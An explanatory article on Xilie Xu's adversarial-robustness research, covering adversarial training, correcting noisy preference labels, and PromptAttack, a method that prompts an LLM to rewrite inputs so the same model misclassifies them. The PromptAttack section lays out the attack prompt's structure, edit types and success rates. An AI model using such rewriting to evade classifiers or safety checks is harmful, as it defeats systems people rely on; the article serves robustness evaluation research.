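# Xilie Xu's research on adversarial robustness and on language models that attack themselves

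## Who is Xilie Xu, and what is adversarial robustness?

Xilie Xu (徐曦烈) is a computer scientist who earned his doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and now works in quantitative finance. His research concerns adversarial robustness, the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Between 2020 and 2025 he published ten conference and journal papers on this and related problems. The best known, PromptAttack (2024), has a language model write altered sentences that the same model then misclassifies.

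### Attacks, budgets and defences

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still mislabel one that somebody has altered very slightly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example if its true label is unchanged (a person still sees a cat) but the model gets it wrong.

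Researchers define "slightly" with an adversarial budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make to any one input value. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and this budget lets each of them change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is hard to see, but the attacker may change every value at once, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

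The standard way to find a harmful combination of shifts is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. From these the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows, for each input value, whether raising or lowering it would do more damage. PGD then repeats one update:

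x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ℓ) )

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With steps of 2, the red value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection would move it back to 128.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each training step the trainer attacks the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly. For a model f and n training pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the goal is

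min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x̃ of ℓ( f(x̃), yᵢ ), with x̃ within ε of xᵢ.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attack has altered them. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Many researchers therefore report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Adversarial training often lowers standard accuracy while raising robust accuracy, and much of Xu's early work is about reducing that loss.

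### Career and collaborators

Xu started working on the subject as an undergraduate at Taishan College, Shandong University, where he studied from 2017 to 2021. In an older CV, he names Lizhen Cui as his adviser there and lists a short internship on adversarial machine learning and privacy at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, in the summer of 2021. That August, he began his doctorate at NUS under Mohan Kankanhalli.

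The university conferred the degree in July 2025. According to his homepage, Xu began an internship at the trading firm Baiont Quant in June 2024 and became a quantitative researcher there in August 2025, applying AI to financial data. He is no longer at NUS, and his pages list no professorship.

Xu's most frequent co-author is Jingfeng Zhang, who was at NUS when they first published together and later moved to the University of Auckland. The two shared first authorship on five papers between 2020 and 2023. Masashi Sugiyama, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, co-wrote all five, and Feng Liu, later of the University of Melbourne, co-wrote three. Xu shared first authorship of PromptAttack with Keyi Kong of Shandong University. Xu is the sole first author of AutoLoRa, a method for fine-tuning robust image models.

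Xu sorts his research into three lines. The oldest, with papers from 2020 to 2022, improves adversarial training for models that learn from labelled data. Another evaluates and strengthens applications of machine learning, such as statistical tests and language models. It includes PromptAttack and a competition at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where his team won the prize for attacking a model that reads both images and text. The third covers robust pre-training, fine-tuning, privacy and alignment for foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks.

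### Training on milder attacks

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), the first paper in this work, Zhang, Xu and colleagues identified a weakness of adversarial training. They observed that PGD keeps altering an image after it has already fooled the model. By the last steps, the model's internal representation of an altered cat image may lie deep among those of trucks. The model then has to fit both the real trucks and the altered cats, which is nearly impossible, and its accuracy suffers.

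Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD early. Once the model misclassifies the altered picture, the attack takes at most τ more steps, with τ usually between 0 and 3. If the model keeps classifying the picture correctly, the attack runs to its full length. Attacks are mild early in training, when the model is easy to fool, and lengthen without a preset schedule as it becomes more robust. Stopping early also saves computation, because every PGD step requires a pass through the network.

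On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary adversarial training had given a large network 87.30% standard accuracy and 45.80% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The friendly version reached 89.34% and 46.13% with a training budget of 8/255. Doubling the budget lowered standard accuracy to 87.00% but raised robust accuracy to 49.86%. The method helps most when the budget is large. In tests on a smaller network, ordinary adversarial training broke down once the budget passed about 0.06 (roughly 15/255), while the friendly version kept working.

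The paper establishes that the harshest available attack is often the wrong one to train on. Its results do not establish the authors' broader conclusion that robustness need not compromise accuracy on unaltered data, because the main comparisons include only adversarially trained networks. The trade-off also reappears when the authors add early stopping to TRADES, a stronger training method that uses both original and attacked pictures. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60%, while robust accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. The paper's scores are now out of date, and they were measured with PGD and similar attacks, without AutoAttack.

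### Correcting wrong labels in human preferences

Xu's later work on language-model alignment deals with faults in the training data rather than in the input. To make a model helpful and harmless, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. People make mistakes, and some may mislabel on purpose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are usually unreliable.

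Earlier remedies such as rDPO leave the labels alone and adjust the training loss to allow for an estimated error rate. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference on which Kong and Xu share first authorship, instead find the wrong labels and flip them. Their method, PerpCorrect, rests on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text: the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For each pair they compute

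PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen response) − log PPL(prompt + rejected response).

A well-aligned model should assign a higher probability to the better response, so the difference is low if the label is right and high if someone has swapped the labels.

The catch is that this needs a model that is already aligned. With an unaligned one, the authors found, the differences for right and wrong labels pile up together around zero. PerpCorrect gets round this in stages:

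1. Align a surrogate model on a small set of pairs known to be correct, about 50 of them. The differences now form two overlapping humps, to which the method fits two normal curves.
2. Take the pairs with the most extreme differences, flip the labels of those at the high end, and align the surrogate on them as well. Repeating this pulls the humps apart.
3. Set a threshold where the two curves cross and flip every label above it. The area where the curves overlap gives an estimate of the errors that remain, and the method keeps the round with the smallest.

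(One passage in the paper reverses the threshold and flips the pairs below it, but in both the definition and the abstract, a high difference indicates a wrong label.) Developers can then train the final model on the corrected data with any alignment method.

Kong and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in existing datasets. They measured reward accuracy, a winning rate against the preferred responses in a held-out test set. With 40% of labels flipped in the Golden HH dataset, the open model Llama2-7B scored 53.15% after plain DPO and 94.92% after PerpCorrect. A fairer comparison is with rDPO, the best existing remedy, which scored 90.45%, about four and a half points below PerpCorrect. The gap was wider on the harder OASST1 dataset with the smaller model phi-2, where PerpCorrect scored 68.49%, rDPO 45.20%, and plain DPO 52.42%.

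PerpCorrect helps little when noise is low. With 10% of labels flipped, it beat rDPO by less than a point on Golden HH, and combining it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did very slightly worse than PPO alone. Reducing the number of clean examples from 50 to 10 lowered accuracy at 40% noise from 95.43% to 81.40%. Xu and coauthors also concede that the method is slow because it retrains a surrogate as large as the final model several times.

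Random flips may not resemble real mistakes. If an experimenter creates every error by swapping two labels, swapping them back will always correct it. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data with no errors added and found that deleting suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping them. In one test, a committee of six reward models (models that score responses) identified suspect pairs by majority vote. On a safety dataset, deleting those pairs raised the trained model's average reward from 6.318 to 8.478, while flipping them cut it to 3.179. In another dataset, many of the pairs the committee marked had vague or empty prompts, which relabelling can't fix. Flipping did help on one of the four datasets, Anthropic's HH.

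Yeh and Li cite PerpCorrect but did not test it. The most similar method they tested also uses perplexities, but it uses an unaligned model and a different rule for choosing pairs, so its mostly poor scores are not a substitute for testing PerpCorrect.

Other researchers have also left out a direct comparison with PerpCorrect. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), led by Yifan Xu of Hong Kong Baptist University rather than Xilie Xu, argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the chance of a mistake depends on what the annotator is reading. They cite PerpCorrect for using perplexity as a warning sign, but their main experiments compare only with DPO, rDPO and three other methods. Wang and colleagues do not compare their method with PerpCorrect either. It is also missing from the baselines in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *PLC-DPO* (2026), although PLC-DPO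 also corrects labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes PerpCorrect briefly. None of these five later papers tests it head-to-head against rDPO, and its lead over rDPO still rests on experiments by the team that developed it.

Xu's other late paper, on which he and Zihao Luo share first authorship, is about privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changes the method for fine-tuning image generators to make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a picture was in the training data. The change reduced the attacker's success rate from 82.27% to 51.97%, close to a coin toss.

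### Stated views

Xu's public positions are those in his papers, and they are practical. Zhang and colleagues open the 2020 paper by citing medicine and self-driving cars as areas where safety requires networks that withstand attack. Kong and colleagues warn that mislabelled preferences can lead a language model to produce useless or even malicious text. Both groups argue that developers should find and repair such weaknesses before people depend on the system.

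Xu lists four talks on the same subjects between August 2023 and April 2024, covering robust pre-training, robust foundation models, PromptAttack and the evaluation of language models' robustness. He also lists a post on training robust foundation models, written with Zhang for the 2024 blog track of the ICLR conference. His homepage lists nothing on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.

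## How does PromptAttack make a language model fool itself, and what did it find?

An attacker can shift a pixel in an image by 8/255, but can't change a word by a small numerical amount. To attack text, the attacker instead misspells words, swaps them or rephrases the sentence while trying to keep its meaning. Researchers have often run such attacks on models they can download, then reused the same altered sentences to test other models. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (2024), Xu, Kong and colleagues describe PromptAttack, which gets the altered sentences from the model being tested.

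### Tests made for other models

The fixed test they wanted to improve on is AdvGLUE, a harder version of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Many of the methods need a target model, and the team used versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current chatbots. They kept only the generated sentences that fooled all three target models. AdvGLUE++, from 2023, consists of attacks on three open chatbots: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B (the numbers give billions of parameters).

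In a workshop talk, *Towards Effective and Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Model's Adversarial Robustness*, Xu (2024) called this way of testing ineffective and inefficient. A sentence that fools BERT may not fool GPT-3.5, so a good score may only mean that the test targets some other model's weaknesses. Building the test sets also takes powerful hardware, because the attacks compute gradients. Xu and colleagues estimate that AdvGLUE took 50 seconds per sentence and 16 GB of graphics memory, and that AdvGLUE++ took 330 seconds and 105 GB. They estimate that PromptAttack takes 2 seconds per sentence on GPT-3.5 and needs no local hardware, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

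### How the attack works

Each request to the model has three parts:

1. The original input gives a sentence and its correct label.
2. The attack objective asks for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label.
3. The attack guidance names one small edit and tells the model to return only the new sentence.

The attacker then gives the new sentence to the same model as an ordinary classification question. The attack doesn't use the model's internal parameters, so anyone with paid access to a chatbot can do it. In the published example, a film review jokes that the only excitement comes when "you get to leave the theatre!" GPT-3.5 correctly labelled it negative. Asked to add at most two characters to the end, GPT-3.5 added ":)" and then labelled the result positive.

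A rewrite has to pass a filter before it counts. If the edit is to characters or words, at most 15% of the words may differ from the original. Every rewrite must also reach a minimum BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. To compute it, a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the program matches each word with the most similar one in the other sentence. If p is the average similarity of these matches for the original's words and q the average for the rewrite's words, then

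BERTScore = 2pq / (p + q).

The minimum for each task is the average score of AdvGLUE's own sentences, between 0.92 and 0.94. If a rewrite falls short, the attack submits the original sentence instead, which counts as a failure. The attack success rate is

(sentences the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (sentences it labels correctly before the attack).

If a model gets 90 of 100 sentences right and the attack then makes it mislabel 45 of those 90, the rate is 50%.

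Two additions make the attack stronger. The few-shot variant puts five worked examples of the edit into the request. The ensemble tries nine different edits on every sentence and, from the rewrites that pass the filter and fool the model, picks the one with the highest BERTScore.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The team ran its tests in 2023 on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and on two open models, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the figures are history. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), whether one statement follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). MNLI comes in two versions, which makes six test sets. The average success rates, in percent, were:

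| Model under attack | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack, nine edits | PromptAttack, nine edits with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51 | 6.64 | 42.54 | 48.34 |
| Llama2-7B | 37.58 | 9.77 | 50.82 | 40.08 |
| Llama2-13B | 40.76 | 10.36 | 63.20 | 61.80 |

AdvGLUE++ scores so low because most of its successful sentences exceed the 15% limit on changed words. Without the filter, it reaches 39.23% on GPT-3.5, still well below PromptAttack's unfiltered 59.15%.

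On GPT-3.5, the gap between PromptAttack's few-shot ensemble and AdvGLUE was largest on SST-2, where the ensemble succeeded 75.23% of the time and AdvGLUE 33.04%. On the other five test sets, the ensemble averaged about 43% and AdvGLUE about 24%.

Worked examples in the attack request improved GPT-3.5's attacks but made Llama2-7B's worse. The smaller model tended to copy the format of the examples, returning the original sentence, an arrow and then the rewrite, and the filter rejected many of these outputs.

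Much of PromptAttack's lead comes from repetition. The next table shows each edit's success rate against GPT-3.5 when used alone, averaged over the six test sets.

| Level | Edit | Without worked examples (%) | With worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Misspell up to two words | 10.09 | 10.05 |
| Character | Change up to two letters | 14.60 | 16.58 |
| Character | Add up to two characters at the end | 8.85 | 10.37 |
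| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.23 | 6.76 |
| Word | Delete up to two words that add no meaning | 5.31 | 8.41 |
| Word | Add up to two neutral words | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless handle, such as @fasuv3 | 13.70 | 15.23 |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | 9.57 | 14.96 |
| Sentence | Change the syntax | 11.75 | 16.99 |

The best single edit succeeds about 17% of the time, less often than AdvGLUE. PromptAttack reaches 48.34% because it gets nine tries at each sentence, while AdvGLUE is one fixed set. AdvGLUE has an advantage too, because its makers discarded generated sentences that failed to fool their own target models. A fair test would give each method the same number of tries.

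Chance may also inflate the ensemble's score. The main tests used OpenAI's default settings, under which GPT-3.5's output is partly random. GPT-3.5 could therefore label a borderline sentence differently on a second run even if the sentence hadn't changed, and the ensemble's nine rewrites allow nine chances for this to happen. Xu and colleagues report no control in which they submit the unaltered sentence nine times.

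They conclude that sentence-level edits are the strongest. With worked examples that is true on average, but only because of SST-2, where changing the syntax succeeded 48.87% of the time and paraphrasing 39.18%. On the other five test sets, changing up to two letters succeeded 16% of the time on average, and changing the syntax 11%.

### Whose sentences work best?

The case for PromptAttack depends on the idea that a model's own sentences are the best test of its weaknesses. The team's transfer experiments, which use one model's sentences to attack another, only partly support this. Sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself fooled Llama2-7B 64.91% of the time and Llama2-13B 73.84% of the time. Both rates are higher than the Llama models achieved against themselves. For a weak model, the ability of the model writing the attack seems to matter more than whether the model attacks itself.

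In the other direction, Llama2-7B's sentences fooled GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time, slightly below the 42.54% success rate of GPT-3.5's attacks on itself without worked examples. The paper lists a 63.20% transfer rate from Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B, but that whole column repeats the figures for Llama2-13B attacking itself. This looks like a copying error, so the true transfer rate is unknown.

Llama2-13B seems to have been more vulnerable than the smaller Llama2-7B on these tasks. It did worse when each model attacked itself, which could be merely because it writes better attacks, but it was also easier to fool with GPT-3.5's sentences and, by about three points, with AdvGLUE's.

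### Worked examples and roles in the task prompt

Worked examples can also go into the prompt that asks the model to classify a sentence, as a possible defence. The model learns the task from these examples without retraining, which is called in-context learning. Xu and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples. They also compared task-oriented prompts, which state the job, with role-oriented prompts, which tell the model to act as, for example, a sentiment classifier.

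The effect of examples depended on the model. On MNLI-mm, the version of MNLI with texts from unfamiliar kinds of source, adding examples to a task-oriented prompt lowered the average success rate of four attacks on GPT-3.5 from 36.59% to 31.64%, but nearly doubled it on Llama2-7B, from 35.53% to 69.35%. Llama2-7B's rate rose even more on QNLI, from 4.43% to 59.55%. With task-oriented prompts, examples helped GPT-3.5 on four test sets but hurt it on QQP and QNLI.

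In an appendix, the team guesses that Llama2 understands the examples less well than GPT-3.5 does, and that they confuse it about the task. (The same passage reverses the GPT-3.5 result, which the main text states correctly.) The guess is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish a model that has become easier to attack from one that is confused about the task, because a model that answers almost at random will change many of its answers after any edit. Accuracy on the unaltered sentences would help distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report it.

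The paper's tables contradict its claim that role-oriented prompts always lower the attack's success rate and so might serve as a defence. Against Llama2-7B on MNLI-mm, with no worked examples in either prompt, the nine-edit attack succeeded 50.58% of the time with a task-oriented prompt and 55.30% with a role-oriented one. Across all test sets, with and without examples, role-oriented prompts lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by a few points or less, but raised it on Llama2-7B in 7 of 12.

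These tables contain other errors. For the few-shot ensemble against GPT-3.5 on MNLI-mm, the printed average is 45.97%, but the four figures beside it average 44.10%, which matches the main results. In the table for the other version of MNLI, the printed average is also 45.97%, but the corresponding four figures average 56.43% and seem to come from the test without the filter. Neither error changes the headline result.

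### Did the labels stay the same?

An adversarial example must keep its true label. If GPT-3.5 turns a negative review into a positive one and then labels it positive, it has made no mistake. This can easily happen because GPT-3.5 is asked to write a sentence that should be classified as positive, and the easiest way to do that is to make the review more positive.

In some of the published successes, a reader could reasonably disagree with the official label. For example, one review calls the film *Chelsea Walls* a "triple-espresso endurance challenge" with almost nothing to interest an audience. In GPT-3.5's version, the film "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge" despite its lack of interesting elements, and the official label is still negative.

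The filter can't rule out such changes. BERTScore averages over all the words, so changing one word in a long sentence barely lowers it, even if that reverses the meaning. The limit on changed words has the same weakness, and it doesn't apply to sentence-level edits. The ensemble makes this worse because it selects rewrites that change the model's answer, and changing the meaning is a good way to do that. If some rewrites had new true labels, the attack would have a success rate above zero even against a perfect classifier.

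Wang and colleagues used similar automatic checks for AdvGLUE, then paid people to label the sentences. Only about 10% of the sentences their attack methods generated kept the original label in the judgement of at least four out of five annotators. Those methods predate chatbots, and GPT-3.5 may well preserve meaning better, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to apply to PromptAttack. Xu and colleagues report no human check of PromptAttack's sentences.

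Their defence relies on BERTScore. They call success rates without the filter meaningless, and they show that PromptAttack keeps its lead when the filter is stricter. With a minimum score of 0.95 on QNLI, the few-shot ensemble still succeeded almost 48% of the time, while AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ each stayed below 10%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on loose paraphrases. But for the reason above, a high BERTScore isn't evidence that the original label still applies.

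Other results in the paper cast doubt on the SST-2 figure. The team also tested BERT and RoBERTa models, which it had trained for each task, on the sentences written to fool GPT-3.5. These models gave the "wrong" answer 74% to 78% of the time on SST-2, about as often as GPT-3.5, but only 19% to 33% of the time on the other test sets. The models may share a weakness, but many of the reviews may also have become positive.

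*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, lists chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, among the methods proposed to improve robustness. When Xu's team tried it with GPT-3.5 on SST-2, the attack's success rate rose from 76.98% to 85.74%. They take this as a sign of the attack's power, but one would also expect the increase if the attack had really changed the sentences' tone and careful reading revealed it.

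The best evidence that GPT-3.5 is fragile comes from edits that almost never change a sentence's meaning. When the attack request included worked examples, adding a random handle fooled the model on 15.23% of the sentences it had labelled correctly, and changing one or two letters fooled it on 16.58%. Each is about a third of the headline rate. Some of these failures may be due to chance, but few can have happened because the edit changed the correct label.

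### Worked examples on newer models

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4o, two Gemini models and two smaller open models on eight adversarial test sets. To make sure the labels were right, they chose sets that people had checked carefully or that followed well-defined rules. Every prompt contained eight worked examples. Some prompts gave only the answers, some added an explanation of the correct answer, and some explained how each possible answer could be justified.

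Explaining every possible answer gave the best accuracy on six to eight of the eight sets, depending on the model. On the second round of ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to trick models, GPT-4o scored 61.05% with plain examples, 63.87% with explanations of the correct answer and 67.61% with explanations of every answer. The method reduced accuracy on ordinary data, with GPT-4o falling from 83.65% to 78.85% on QQP.

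Chain-of-thought prompting also helped GPT-4o, which rose to 65.55% on the same ANLI round when given plain examples and told to think step by step. The opposite happened to GPT-3.5 under PromptAttack. The contrast is suggestive at most, because the sentences in ANLI have carefully checked labels and the models and tasks also differ.

Honda and Oka found larger gains on stronger models and argue that their method needs good reasoning ability. This fits the Xu team's guess that a model must understand worked examples to benefit from them. The smallest model tested, DeepSeek-R1-8B, improved on most datasets but fell from 48.55% to 41.95% on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Because every prompt included examples, the experiment does not show whether plain examples still protect large models and harm small ones. It also did not test any model on sentences that the model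 itself had generated.

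## How can an image model learn to resist attack without labels?

PromptAttack tests a finished model, whereas two papers that Xu published in 2023 are about training image models. Ordinary adversarial training needs a label for every picture, and labelling a million photographs is expensive. In both papers, the developer instead uses unlabelled pictures to train a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a representation), and attacks the extractor throughout this training. Labels are needed only later, to train a classifier on the representations. One paper's method is meant to make the extractor more accurate and robust, and the other's is meant to reduce the computation needed to train it.

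### Contrastive learning under attack

Contrastive learning gets its training signal from the pictures themselves. A program makes two versions, or views, of each picture by random cropping, flipping and recolouring. The extractor learns to give the two views of one picture similar representations, and views of different pictures dissimilar ones. For views a and b of the same picture, the loss is

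ℓ_CL(a, b) = − log [ exp(s(a, b)/t) / Σ_{z≠a} exp(s(a, z)/t) ] − log [ exp(s(a, b)/t) / Σ_{z≠b} exp(s(b, z)/t) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, which lies between −1 and 1, and z runs over the views in the current batch. The constant t controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability of picking b as the partner of a, and the second is the probability of picking a as the partner of b. In a batch of 512 pictures, each view has 1,023 possible partners.

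Ziyu Jiang and colleagues added attacks in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020). They reasoned that models are fragile partly because small changes to an input can cause large changes in its representation, which is what contrastive learning trains against. In adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), the attacker has no label to aim at, so it uses PGD to alter both views until they no longer seem to belong together. The loss combines the attacked views, ã and b̃, with the originals:

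ℓ_ACL = (1 + ω) · ℓ_CL(ã, b̃) + (1 − ω) · ℓ_CL(a, b).

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. ACL sets it to 0, so both parts count equally.

DynACL is the strongest earlier variant and the one Xu's team set out to improve. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) traced ACL's weakness to its random alterations, which can crop away nine tenths of a picture. Contrastive learning needs strong alterations because they make views of different cats overlap, which leads the model to represent the cats similarly. But strong alterations also make the training pictures look unlike the test pictures, and two pictures from different classes can both end up entirely black. Altering pictures at a fixed medium strength gave 41.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 46.23% of ordinary adversarial training with labels.

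DynACL starts with strong alterations and weakens them every 50 epochs (passes through the data), while ω rises from 0 to about 0.63. This raised ACL's robust accuracy from 37.62% to 45.04% but lowered its standard accuracy from 79.32% to 77.41%. A short extra stage of training on labels produced by a clustering algorithm raised robust accuracy to 46.46% and standard accuracy to 79.81%. The labelled baseline was slightly less robust but had a standard accuracy of 84.35%.

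### Three tests of an extractor

To measure what an extractor has learned, researchers add a classifier and train it with labels. They do this in three ways:

- **Standard linear fine-tuning** freezes the extractor and trains only a linear classifier, on unaltered pictures.
- **Adversarial linear fine-tuning** also freezes the extractor, but trains the classifier on attacked pictures.
- **Adversarial full fine-tuning** uses the extractor as a starting point and trains the whole network on attacked pictures.

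The first is the strictest test of pre-training, because any robustness has to come from the extractor. Full fine-tuning can make up for poor pre-training. RobustSSL, a public benchmark, uses all three and measures standard accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. Zhang and Xu reported in their ICLR blog post, *Towards Robust Foundation Models* (2024), that their own method, adversarial invariant regularization, ranked first on the benchmark.

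### Adversarial invariant regularization

In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that two independent causes, content and style, together produce an image, and that only the content determines its label. In a photograph of a cat, the content is the cat, and the style includes the lighting and framing. Random cropping or recolouring should then change only the style, so the model's answer should not depend on which alteration is used. The entirely black crops that Luo and colleagues found are a counterexample, since a strong enough crop removes the cat.

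As there are no labels, each picture counts as a class of its own, y. An attack adds a step, from the picture x to an attacked version x̃ and from there to y. The paper writes

p(y | x) = p(y | x̃) · p(x̃ | x)

and requires the right-hand side to be the same for any two alterations. As a general rule this equation is wrong. If several attacked versions are possible, one has to add them up:

p(y | x) = Σ_x̃ p(y | x̃) · p(x̃ | x).

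The product for a single x̃ is the probability of getting both x̃ and the class y. If the attack always turns x into the same x̃, the product equals p(y | x), but then p(x̃ | x) is 1 and can be left out. Xu's team instead uses a similarity score in place of this factor, so the penalty doesn't follow from the causal argument.

The penalty itself uses two scores for each picture k in a batch. The first, p(k), is exp(s/t) for the original picture and its attacked view, divided by the sum of that quantity over the batch. The second, r(k), does the same for the attacked view and the view before the attack. With subscripts for the two alterations, the penalty is

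AIR = Σₖ p₁(k) r₁(k) · log [ p₁(k) r₁(k) / ( p₂(k) r₂(k) ) ].

The penalty is zero if both alterations give the same products. Xu and colleagues call it a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike a true KL divergence, the penalty can be negative, because the products need not sum to 1. In a batch of two pictures, products of 0.09 and 0.09 under one alteration and 0.25 and 0.25 under the other give a penalty of about −0.18, which is lower than the penalty for perfect agreement.

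With a budget of zero, the attacked view is the same as the unattacked one, so the score r(k) is equal for every picture and only p(k) is left to compare. Apart from a constant factor, this gives the standard invariant regularization that Jovana Mitrovic and colleagues proposed in 2021 for contrastive learning without attacks. This penalty is a true KL divergence because the scores p(k) sum to 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.5 under one alteration and 0.7 and 0.3 under the other, the penalty is about 0.09. The full method uses the ACL loss plus half of this older penalty and half of the new one, which has a budget of 8/255.

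The code in Zhang and Xu's blog post computes a different penalty from the one in the paper. PyTorch's KL function requires the logarithms of the first set of probabilities, but the code passes it the probabilities themselves. In a batch of 512, the result is almost exactly the negative entropy of the second set, so minimising it would mainly even out the similarities across the batch. If the paper's experiments ran the same code, they tested this penalty instead.

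### Does it work?

The team pre-trained ResNet-18, a small image network, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of photographs with ten classes each, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The table shows DynACL's accuracy in percent without and with the new method.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Robust, without | Robust, with | Standard, without | Standard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
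| CIFAR-10 | Standard linear | 45.05 | 45.17 | 75.39 | 78.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial full | 50.52 | 50.60 | 81.86 | 82.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard linear | 19.31 | 20.45 | 45.67 | 46.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial full | 24.70 | 25.34 | 57.22 | 57.44 |
| STL-10 | Standard linear | 46.49 | 47.66 | 69.59 | 72.30 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial full | 45.64 | 48.10 | 72.14 | 73.10 |

Every figure goes up, but robustness improves by only about one point or less, except on STL-10 with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the robustness gains are close to zero. The team repeated each fine-tuning three times but seems to have pre-trained each extractor only once, so the error margins don't include variation between pre-training runs.

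The baselines are also uncertain. Luo and colleagues had reported a standard accuracy of 77.41% for DynACL on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.39% in the table, and against their figure the gain shrinks from 2.69 points to 0.67. For plain ACL, the new method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.39% to 38.89%. But the team's other paper from the same year, *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, gives a baseline of 39.19%, which is higher than the improved score. The baselines differ even though the team says in both papers that it used the extractor ACL's developers had released.

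The method improved results in almost every setting. These included larger networks, two other variants of ACL, and Imagenette, a dataset of 256-by-256-pixel images, where DynACL's robust accuracy rose from 57.15% to 58.34%. The largest gains came when the team pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. With ACL pre-training on CIFAR-10 and adversarial linear fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 28.58% to 36.10% and robust accuracy from 11.09% to 13.30%.

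Most of the improvement comes from the new penalty, which alone raised ACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.39% to 38.70%. The older penalty alone raised it to only 37.51%. The product in the causal equation matters much less. Robust accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points when the team penalised differences in p(k) and r(k) separately.

The paper also claims consistent gains under 15 kinds of ordinary damage to pictures. But when DynACL was pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, the paper's method lowered accuracy from 56.31% to 54.89% at the mildest level of damage, and by more than two points at the higher levels. The baseline may be the problem, because its accuracy was slightly higher on damaged pictures (56.31%) than on undamaged ones (56.09%).

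### Choosing which pictures to train on

With adversarial invariant regularization, ACL still attacks every picture in every epoch, so pre-training takes no less computation. The coreset paper reduces the number of pictures by using a coreset, a small subset that can be used in place of the whole collection.

To choose one without labels, Xu and colleagues define the representational divergence of a picture x as

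RD(x) = max over x̃ of d( h(x̃), h(x) ), with x̃ within ε of x,

where h is the network's output and d is a measure of distance, here the KL divergence. It is the largest change in output that an attacker can cause within the budget. The best coreset would be the one that, after training, gives the lowest total divergence on a separate set of unlabelled validation pictures.

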